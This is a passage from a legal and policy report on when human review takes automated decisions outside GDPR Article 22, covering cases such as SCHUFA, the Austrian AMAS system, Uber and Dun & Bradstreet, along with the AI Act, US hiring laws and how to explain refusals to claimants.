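Once the review is running, the office should keep planting errors in the queue. The EDPS, the Global Privacy Assembly and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens all recommend this, though the AEPD asks only for continuous review. In some X-ray screening, software already inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. The EDPS describes how this is supposed to keep people alert, but gives no figures on how well it works.

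The benefits office should likewise tell reviewers the same day which planted errors they missed, and should explain the tests in advance, since the Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors but claimants keep winning objections about the same kind of mistake, the test has failed, probably because reviewers have learned to recognise the test files.

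The EDPS also proposes rotating operators between tasks so that they don't fall into a routine. This may keep them alert, but reviewers who change tasks too often will not learn the rules well enough to spot subtle errors. The EDPS checklist cites no test of rotation.

Overrides are also evidence about the tool. The Global Privacy Assembly recommends looking for patterns in the decisions that reviewers reject, and the EDPS recommends analysing the cause of each failure. Suppose 12 overrides in a month concern claimants whose working hours had recently fallen. If reviewers catch one such error in ten, the tool made about 120 errors, and about 108 took effect. The office would miss those 108 if it treated the 12 overrides as proof that the review was working. It should change the source of the income figure and reopen the other refusals. Reviewers should be able to report such a pattern, but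 the Dutch authority adds that the organisation must not leave them responsible for overseeing the whole process.

The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a faulty design. The organisation should not deploy it until it has dealt with the risks. Frequent intervention is not always a sign of faulty design, since an official who often grants hardship waivers may be using discretion that the law gives her. The EDPS does not specify how often is too often, so the benefits office should set a limit before launch. It should compare that limit with an estimate of how many recommendations are wrong, because reviewers who rarely notice errors will rarely override the tool, however badly it works.

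## Judging whether the law counts the decision as automated

The benefits office now has ten reviewers who spend 25 minutes on each recommended refusal, while its tool approves claims by itself. The office still has to find out which of these decisions the law treats as automated. Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with serious effects in only three situations, and it gives the people concerned extra rights.

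In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, is a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. An office that breaks it therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that no claimant objected. Some scholars had thought that the article applied only if someone invoked it, because it is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions.

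### The elements of Article 22

The prohibition applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal effects for the person or affects her "similarly significantly".

The GDPR does not define a decision, but its preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Even a very simple rule can produce an automated decision. Mike describes a 2019 Finnish case in which the lender Svea Ekonomi automatically excluded credit applicants because of their age. The Finnish data protection ombudsman treated the exclusion as an automated decision and objected that age does not show whether someone can or will repay.

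The ICO, by contrast, does not count "kill questions" in recruitment as decisions, because they apply a fixed rule. The difference may be that the right to work is a legal requirement, whereas Svea Ekonomi used its age limit in place of assessing the applicant. In the EU, a tool that applies a simple rule may still fall under Article 22.

Most disputes concern the word "solely", since nearly every deployer can name a person who takes part. The Article 29 Working Party wrote in its guidelines, since endorsed by its successor, the European Data Protection Board, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision,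 and should consider all the relevant data.

Portugal's data protection authority reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about a university that planned to monitor exams with software. The software would analyse webcam footage to estimate how likely it was that a student had cheated, and professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that the professors had the final say. According to Mike, the authority rejected this argument because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for their own decision, so they might routinely confirm the system's suggestions. An organisation can therefore fail the test before it uses the system to make any decisions.

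In two other cases, Spain's AEPD accepted that human involvement kept the decisions outside Article 22. At Caixabank, employees used their own judgement when they set credit terms with the help of customer profiles. At the dating app Grindr, employees examined automated warnings before they removed content or blocked accounts. Mike doubts that an authority could still accept such a process without looking at the workload, because moderators who face millions of items a day may simply confirm the warnings. The rest of the GDPR applies even when Article 22 does not, and Caixabank had to pay €6 million, partly because it had not properly told customers about the profiles.

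Mike also cites the legal scholar Sarra, who argues that the organisation must prove that a person intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this would mean that a reviewer who reads a file carefully and confirms a correct refusal has not intervened. It makes more sense to ask whether she would have changed the result if the file had given her a reason to.

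The refusal of a benefit has a legal effect, and the refusal of a loan can have a similarly significant effect. An approval has a legal effect too, so the office cannot assume that Article 22 covers only refusals. Small steps are harder to classify. Mike proposes distinguishing a single missed opportunity from a lower standing within a system. A driver who misses one ride loses little, but a driver who is ranked lower may lose work for months, even if no single step in the ranking matters much. This distinction is one scholar's reading of national decisions, and other authorities may classify such cases differently.

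If all the elements are present, the organisation needs an exception. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, or she must have given explicit consent, or a law must authorise the decision and protect her interests. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and someone who needs the money for her rent can hardly consent freely, so in practice the office needs such a law.

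### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong.

SCHUFA told OQ that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It refused to reveal which factors went into the score and how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether computing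 a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA computed the scores automatically. The Court also concluded that the score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient.

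The Court considered the bank's behaviour only when it assessed the score's effect. Once the score itself is the decision, a person acting at the bank afterwards does not make it less automated. Noguera, in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee took the final decision, but the judgment mentions no such employee. Mike reads the ruling as requiring people to evaluate automated outputs properly, but that requirement comes from the regulators' guidelines. The judgment gives little guidance on how careful a reviewer must be.

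The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to explain the refusal but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had computed the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Under the ruling, a credit agency whose scores play this role must qualify for one of the three exceptions. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring was a sufficient legal basis, and noted that court's serious doubts.

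The Court took the words "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court's findings and did not say how many refusals would be enough. The benefits office's figures show why a percentage alone would be a poor test. If 200 of its 3,000 recommended refusals are wrong and careful reviewers correct exactly those, they still refuse 93% of the claims. A court that treated 90% as "almost all" would find that the tool decides, just as it would if the reviewers signed every recommended refusal.

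The finding also concerned only people with insufficient scores. A bank might refuse nearly all of them and still examine applicants with good scores individually, so an office checking whether SCHUFA applies to it should look at its recommended refusals separately.

Verfassungsblog points out that whether a score counts as a decision can also depend on how a bank uses it. If one bank refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the same score as one factor among many, the score would be a decision when the first bank uses it but not when the second does. Yet the credit agency has to give people some information before it knows how a bank will use the score. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, which would be easier to apply but would also cover scores that never affected anyone.

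### The Austrian job-seeker system

In the SCHUFA case, one company computed the score and another used it. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, did both. It developed AMAS, a system that used data such as age, gender, education, health and care responsibilities to sort job seekers into groups with high, medium or low estimated chances of finding work. An adviser discussed the result with the job seeker and had authority over the final decision.

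The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, with effect from January 2021, unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because the advisers made the final decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that judgment two weeks after SCHUFA (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). It held that a decision can count as automated even if an adviser makes the final decision, because the lenders in SCHUFA did so too. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but the decision would still count as automated if AMAS was decisive for the group in which a job seeker was placed.

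This extends SCHUFA to a case in which the gap in protection is much smaller. The AMS had the score and knew how it was produced, so a job seeker could have asked the AMS to explain it. The word "solely" arguably loses its meaning if a score only has to be decisive, but otherwise the AMS could have escaped Article 22 by adding a formal sign-off between the score and the result. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that the AMS could lawfully process the data for its public task, but saw no provision in the employment service act that authorised an automated decision. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, or to what extent.

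On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports the court's reasons. Advisers always interviewed job seekers first, and their training covered circumstances that AMAS ignored, such as debt, housing and motivation. They could, and sometimes had to, depart from the computed value, and AMAS could not overwrite their corrections. Each office also monitored how often advisers made changes, so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the result.

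These arrangements are sensible, but they mainly show what the AMS expected of its advisers. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation. The court replied that nothing indicated that advisers would use AMAS as the decisive factor. PPC Land gives no figures on how often advisers had departed from the algorithm's recommendation, although a pilot had begun in late 2018. Staff at the Polish job centres could also change a profile but rarely did. The AMS had planned to make AMAS mandatory in 2021 but never did, so the court could not have observed how advisers behaved under mandatory use. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

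### Credit scores after SCHUFA

Later in September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA ruling to the credit agency KSV1870, in a case described by the privacy blog datenschutz-notizen. A consumer had applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part and the agency's score had been decisive.

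The rejection involved two automated decisions, a lawful one by the supplier and an unlawful one by the agency, KSV1870. The authority accepted that the supplier's automated screening was necessary for entering into a contract, although it reprimanded the supplier for telling the consumer too little. KSV1870 could not use the contract exception because it had no contract with the consumer, and neither a law nor her consent allowed the score. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from computing scores about her for automated decisions unless she consents.

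Also in September 2025, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain why it had rejected credit card applications. The company had rejected them without human intervention, but the authority did not fine it for that, so the case is a weaker precedent for Article 22 than it may appear.

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) limited the SCHUFA doctrine by requiring more than a score's possible influence on a decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain how it made automated decisions. A lower court sided with him because a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this because nobody had established that the company had taken any decision about him, let alone that the score had determined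 it. The ruling avoids treating every unused score as a decision, but it creates difficulties for people who do not know what a shop did with their score.

### Uber and Ola

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that employees in a specialist team had examined the cases. A lower court believed Uber, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' part had been little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what they had contributed or how well qualified they were. Mike counts this ruling among those in which nobody could identify a human contribution that determined the result.

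Drivers also took Ola, a competing ride-hailing company, to court. The clearest example of an automated decision in that case was a system that deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid, with no person involved. On appeal, the Amsterdam court also required Ola to explain other automated assessments, such as a score for the probability of fraud.

In another case involving Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision of 17 August 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights association had complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the French data protection authority (CNIL) worked with the Dutch one on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the automated decisions were temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The Dutch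 authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Their effect was significant because a blocked driver could not earn money on the platform.

Uber disputes this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that the company said its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently deactivated an account without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, on the grounds that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and said it would appeal.

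That figure excludes the temporary suspensions and covers only one of the years in question, so it does not show how many drivers were affected overall. If Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, an important part of the decision no longer holds. Uber's argument about brief suspensions is weaker, because a later human review cannot restore the working days a driver has lost.

The fine is far larger than anything at stake in the Amsterdam litigation, but a deployer whose reviewers sign every decision can learn more from the Court of Appeal's 2023 judgment about how much human involvement is enough. The Dutch authority found that nobody had taken part, whereas the court had to decide whether the employees who did take part made a difference.

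### Reforms in the UK and the EU

The UK has narrowed its prohibition. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation has to consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The definition is close to the European regulators' reading of "solely", but Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data, such as health data. Organisations may take most others without a special exception if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which include human intervention on request.

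Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO published its 2026 guidance on these articles as a draft for consultation. The draft shows how the regulator intends to interpret the law, but a deployer should check for a later version before relying on the details.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the situations in which an organisation may take them, which are the same three as today. It would also state that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

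Supporters regard this as a clarification. On a strict reading of the present text, a bank can almost never claim that an automated decision is necessary, because its staff could always assess the application by hand. The Austrian authority read the exception less strictly when it accepted the energy supplier's screening. Opponents answer that the exception would then cover almost any automated contract decision a company finds convenient, and that people would lose a right they can invoke by name. The proposal would give companies more certainty, but the word "necessary" would do little to limit automation if it no longer mattered whether a human could decide instead.

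The proposal would not change the meaning of "solely", so the dispute about token reviewers would continue. It is also separate from the omnibus law on AI that has postponed duties under the AI Act. The present Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a new one.

### Oversight duties under the AI Act

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for, not on whether a decision is solely automated. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and the duties apply even if a person makes every decision.

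Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

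An office can comply with these articles and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act rarely requires a person to approve each decision, so the benefits office could let its tool send letters while trained staff monitored it. That arrangement would still need a legal basis under the GDPR. Conversely, Article 22 may not apply to an office whose reviewers decide every claim on its merits, but the office would still break the AI Act if it had not trained them to oversee the tool.

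The high-risk duties for uses such as these now start on 2 December 2027. They do not cover every decision-support system, because a tool that only applies rules written by officials may not count as AI. Employers have reason to review their recruitment tools before December 2027, because European data protection authorities plan a joint enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. An employer whose managers only glance at low-ranked applicants would struggle to explain what part a human played in rejecting them.

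### Three American definitions

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come closest to the European idea of a competent reviewer. They apply to businesses that use the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring and lending. The rules do not apply if the person who decides knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

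Colorado's AI Act, as first enacted in 2024, gave the human's role much less weight. It covered any AI output that assisted in making an important decision and could alter the result, so a thorough reviewer would not have taken the system outside the law. The legislature has since revisited the Act, so a deployer has to check the version in force before relying on this definition.

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including a person's. The employer then has to commission a bias audit and notify candidates.

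Suppose an employer in each place weights a tool's score at 40%, an interview at 35% and a written test at 25%. A trained manager studies all three results and can depart from the weighted total.

| Law | Is the hiring process covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | The manager considers other evidence, unless the score turns out to be decisive |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | No, if the manager's part is real | There is meaningful human involvement |
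| EU AI Act | Yes, once the duties apply | Recruitment is a high-risk use |
| California | No | The manager understands the score, analyses it and can change the result |
| Colorado, as enacted in 2024 | Yes | The score assists the decision and could alter it |
| New York City | Yes | The score has more weight than any other criterion |

New York's rule is the only one here that an auditor could apply using arithmetic alone, but it is also the easiest to avoid. If the employer cut the score's weight to 30% and raised the interview's to 45%, the tool's score would no longer have the greatest weight. It could still determine who gets the job if every candidate received nearly the same interview mark, because the ranking would then depend on the other results.

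### The benefits office under these tests

The office's original arrangement, in which six reviewers spent about four minutes on each claim, would probably count as solely automated under Article 22. The reviewers had formal authority but no time to consider all the relevant data, and the blind test showed that seeing the tool's recommendation eliminated 93% of their disagreements with it. Their signatures would not help the office, because the regulators' guidelines don't treat this kind of involvement as enough.

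Under the new arrangement, the 9,000 approvals a month are solely automated and have legal effects. In the EU, the office therefore needs a law that authorises them and protects claimants, even though most claimants will be pleased with the result. In the UK, the office could issue the approvals without a special exception if it provided the safeguards, unless the tool used health data, for example to assess a disability benefit.

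Whether the law counts the 3,000 recommended refusals as automated depends on what the ten reviewers do with their 25 minutes. The office can show that the reviewers have the payslip, know the benefit rules and are allowed to approve a claim without asking anyone. The Federal Administrative Court in Vienna accepted evidence of this kind in the AMAS case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal would probably also want to know what a reviewer had contributed to the particular refusal, so the office should keep the reviewer's recorded reasons.

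A new blind test would show how decisive the score is, which is the question the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent back. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 1,000 claims, and reviewers who cannot see its recommendations would approve 70 of them. If they approve 65 when they can see the recommendations, the tool has little influence on them, even though they still follow 93.5% of its recommendations. If they approve only 5, the score decides nearly all the claims they would otherwise have approved. None of these courts has required such a comparison, but an office with the second result would be wise to treat its refusals as automated and look for a law that permits them.

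## Telling people enough to challenge a recommendation

A blind test can show the benefits office how strongly its tool influences refusals, but a claimant sees only the letter. To object effectively, she needs to know that the office used a tool, what the tool takes into account and why it recommended refusing her claim. Otherwise she has to guess what went wrong, and the claimant whose hours fell in January might write about her rent when the mistake was in her income.

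### Duties that depend on the reviewer's role

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from the tax authority. Under both, organisations usually give a general notice before any decision. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information later, when she can relate it to her own case.

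The general notice has to explain what leads to a refusal as well as list the types of data used. As Mike describes, the Swedish data protection authority fined the bank Klarna in March 2022 because its notice listed contact, identification and financial information but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. By that standard, the benefits office would have to say that it uses tax records and explain which combinations of income and household size lead to a refusal.

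The three articles require information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions. According to research that Mike cites, national courts disagree on whether the duty also covers other decisions. An office can therefore argue that it doesn't have to explain the tool if its reviewers really decide, which gives it a reason to exaggerate their role.

A claimant can still ask for a copy of her personal data when a person makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the right of access covers a credit profile a company has produced about someone. By the same reasoning, the claimant could obtain her score and the income figure it is based on from the benefits office.

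The AI Act goes further, because some of its duties cover systems that only assist a decision. Article 26(11) requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision based on its output, and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not specify how much the output must have influenced the decision, so a deployer might argue that its reviewer relied on other evidence.

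The notice duty starts on 2 December 2027 with the other high-risk duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the postponement may not cover it.

In the UK, the ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists information about a decision among the safeguards for solely automated decisions. That safeguard does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, but the general notice and the right of access remain.

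Some governments also publish registers of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands has a national register, and UK government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Both can include tools that only support an official's decision. A claimant cannot learn from a register why the office refused her claim, but an advice centre could learn that the tool uses last year's tax records and warn every client whose income has recently fallen.

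| Source of information | What the claimant learns | When | Does it apply if a reviewer really decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | How the tool generally works | Usually before the decision | Courts disagree |
| GDPR, Article 15, logic | How the tool used her data | On request | Courts disagree |
| GDPR, Article 15, copy of data | Her score and the data behind it | On request | Yes |
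| AI Act, Article 26(11) | That the office uses a high-risk system | When the office uses the system on her case | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, after a harmful decision | Yes, if the decision is based on the output |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision | With or after the decision | No |
| Public register | That the tool exists and what it is for | At any time | Usually |

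Some claimants get little from either the AI Act or the GDPR. A tool that only applies rules written by officials may not count as AI under the Act, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a reviewer really decides. A claimant in this position would have to rely on the copy of her data and on national administrative law, which in many countries requires an authority to give reasons for a refusal.

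### Dun & Bradstreet and the limits of a formula

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked how she had been assessed, the agency gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna Administrative Court, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of what the assessment had found.

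In October 2019 another Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, refused because it thought the company had already met its obligation. CK challenged the refusal, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check what it disclosed.

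The CJEU took a different approach in February 2025, holding that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, because its main purpose is to help her give her view and contest the decision. It must let her understand which of her data the company used, however complex the calculation.

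The CJEU suggested that Dun & Bradstreet might meet this standard by telling CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. The company would also have to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the result it had sent her. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough alone.

Under the CJEU's judgment, a company cannot explain a rejection by sending the person a page of mathematics and leaving her to work out the reason. The court did not say that formulas are useless or that a company can always keep them secret. An adviser who represents many claimants might find a serious error in a formula that most of them could not follow.

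A short explanation is easier to use than a formula but harder to check. CK had reason to be suspicious because the refusal contradicted her good score. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a plausible but false explanation, she would have had no such clue. A regulator therefore needs access to the actual calculation even if the claimant receives only a summary.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets prevented it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would reveal such secrets, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

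This prevents a company from deciding for itself that its secret outweighs someone's rights. However, Mike points out that partial disclosure may leave people unable to look for bias or errors. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court sided with CK, so its judgment will probably help later applicants more than it helped her get a phone contract.

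### Written warnings in *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much less disclosure in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The developer kept the method secret, so Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighted his answers and criminal record.

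The court held that this did not violate Loomis's right to due process. Loomis could check the facts that went into the scores, and the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges also have to give other reasons that support the sentence.

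The court also required any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. Judges must also be told that Wisconsin had not yet completed its own validation of the tool, and that the tool's developers had not designed it for sentencing.

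Such warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they are much the same in every defendant's report. Loomis cannot learn from them whether the tool gave too much weight to one of his answers, nor can the judge learn how far to discount the score.

*Loomis* and *Dun & Bradstreet* answered different legal questions. CK invoked a right of access that applies to automated decisions, whereas Loomis had a judge who heard his arguments and gave reasons. The Wisconsin court treated the judge's independent decision as protection against a score that nobody had explained. Yet the Kentucky bail study described earlier found that a recommendation can change judges' decisions even when it gives them little new information. A judge may sincerely believe that the score made no difference, but no one can tell from a single case whether he is right.

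### Two refusal letters

Suppose the benefits office sends this letter to the claimant whose hours fell in January:

> We considered several factors and have refused your claim. A member of staff made this decision.

The letter may be entirely true, but it gives her nothing to check. She doesn't know that the office used a tool, let alone that the tool took her income from last year's tax record. The second sentence may even discourage her from objecting, because it suggests that someone has already considered her situation.

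A more useful letter would say:

> We have refused your claim because the income on record is too high for a household of one adult and one child. Our software recommended the refusal. It used an income of €1,700 a month, from last year's tax record, and savings of €900. If the recorded income had been €1,300 or less, with everything else unchanged, the software would have recommended approval. A reviewer read your claim form and tax record on 12 March. She had the power to approve your claim but agreed with the refusal because of the income in the tax record. She did not use any document from this year.

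The claimant can now see that the office used the wrong income. Her payslip shows €850 a month, well below €1,300. She knows from the last sentence that the reviewer did not use the payslip, so she can object in two lines.

Preparing the letter could also help the office catch mistakes before sending it. A reviewer who has to list the documents she used may notice that the payslip is missing from the list. The software can fill in the data and the €1,300 figure, and the reviewer's recorded reason provides most of the second paragraph. But the office shouldn't let the software write that paragraph alone, because it could easily state that a reviewer had considered documents she never opened.

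### Several true explanations

The statement about €1,300 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in a 2017 paper, partly because an organisation can give them without revealing how its model works. The CJEU's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* is similar.

Suppose the benefits tool calculates its score as follows, with amounts in euros, and recommends approval from 60 points:

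score = 87 − monthly income / 50 + 8 × number of children − savings / 100

With an income of €1,700, one child and savings of €900, the claimant scores 87 − 34 + 8 − 9 = 52. She needs eight more points. An income €400 lower, another child, or savings of €100 instead of €900 would each provide them. With her real income of €850, she would score 69.

All three counterfactuals are true, and the office chooses which one to put in the letter. If the letter mentioned only her savings, she might spend €800 for no reason and never discover that the office had the wrong income for her. The office should therefore list the data it used and give the counterfactuals for any facts that may be out of date or that the claimant could correct.

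The choice of which factors to mention can also hide one that the office would prefer not to explain. If the tool gave points for living in certain districts, a different address might have changed the result too. A letter that mentioned only income would be accurate but would conceal possible discrimination.

A counterfactual also doesn't show that the rule is justified. The Swedish lender Svea Ekonomi, which rejected applicants in Finland because of their age, could truthfully have told someone that it would have considered him if he had been younger. He would have learned the rule, but not why his age was a good reason to refuse him. Similarly, a claimant who knows the formula still doesn't know why the office requires 60 points or why a child is worth eight. To challenge those choices, she or her adviser needs the office's reasons for them and evidence of how they affect different groups.

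The tool's counterfactual describes what it would have recommended, which may differ from what a reviewer would have decided. The software would have recommended approval if the applicant's income had been €1,300, but a reviewer might still have refused because of a missing document. The tool's counterfactual is a good guide to the decision if reviewers accept almost every recommendation, but if they decide independently, the letter also has to explain the reviewer's own reasons.

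Counterfactuals are hard to give when several people compete for the same place. In the earlier training-course example, claimant A would have got course X if claimant B's estimated gain from it had been below 4 instead of 8. The office can hardly tell A this without revealing B's data. It could explain the allocation rule to A and, if she asked for more, let the data protection authority or a court decide what she may see.

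To explain a complex model's output, the office may have to rely on software that approximates how the model behaves on data similar to one person's. Mike cites warnings that such explanations can omit important parts of the model's logic. Mike also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The benefits office can easily do this, because a simple formula is enough to compare an income with a limit. A bank may find that a complex model predicts defaults better, and then has to decide whether the better predictions justify giving applicants a less reliable explanation.

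### Whether the information reaches people

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when employers judge for themselves whether a disclosure duty covers them. Employers that use a covered tool must commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these disclosures and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

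Some of the employers may not have used a tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, so these percentages are not compliance rates. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether it covers them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An employer whose managers formally make each decision may conclude that the law doesn't apply. A candidate who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law.

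Later findings suggest that enforcement has been weak as well. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *Local Law 144 statistics*, on the website AI Audits USA, the city found one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The auditors did not establish that all 17 were actual violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

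Even a published audit may be of little use to a rejected candidate. It compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21/30, or 0.70, below the 0.80 that auditors commonly treat as a warning sign. That might help a regulator or a lawyer with several clients, but a woman can't learn from it why the tool gave her a low score. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same study of the 391 employers, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

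Individual access requests have achieved more in some cases. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that six Uber drivers used them to ask how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to disclose specified data and explain certain automated decisions.

These drivers had to go to an appeal court to get their answers, which few people can do alone. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report from the German political foundation FES, finds that authorities widely under-enforce data rights at work. It recommends making it easier for organisations to enforce these rights on behalf of groups of workers.

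### The dispute over access requests

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would change Article 22 and also make it easier to refuse access requests. Currently, an organisation may refuse a request or charge a fee if it can show that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Under the proposal, this would include cases in which people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*. Organisations would also need less proof that a request is excessive.

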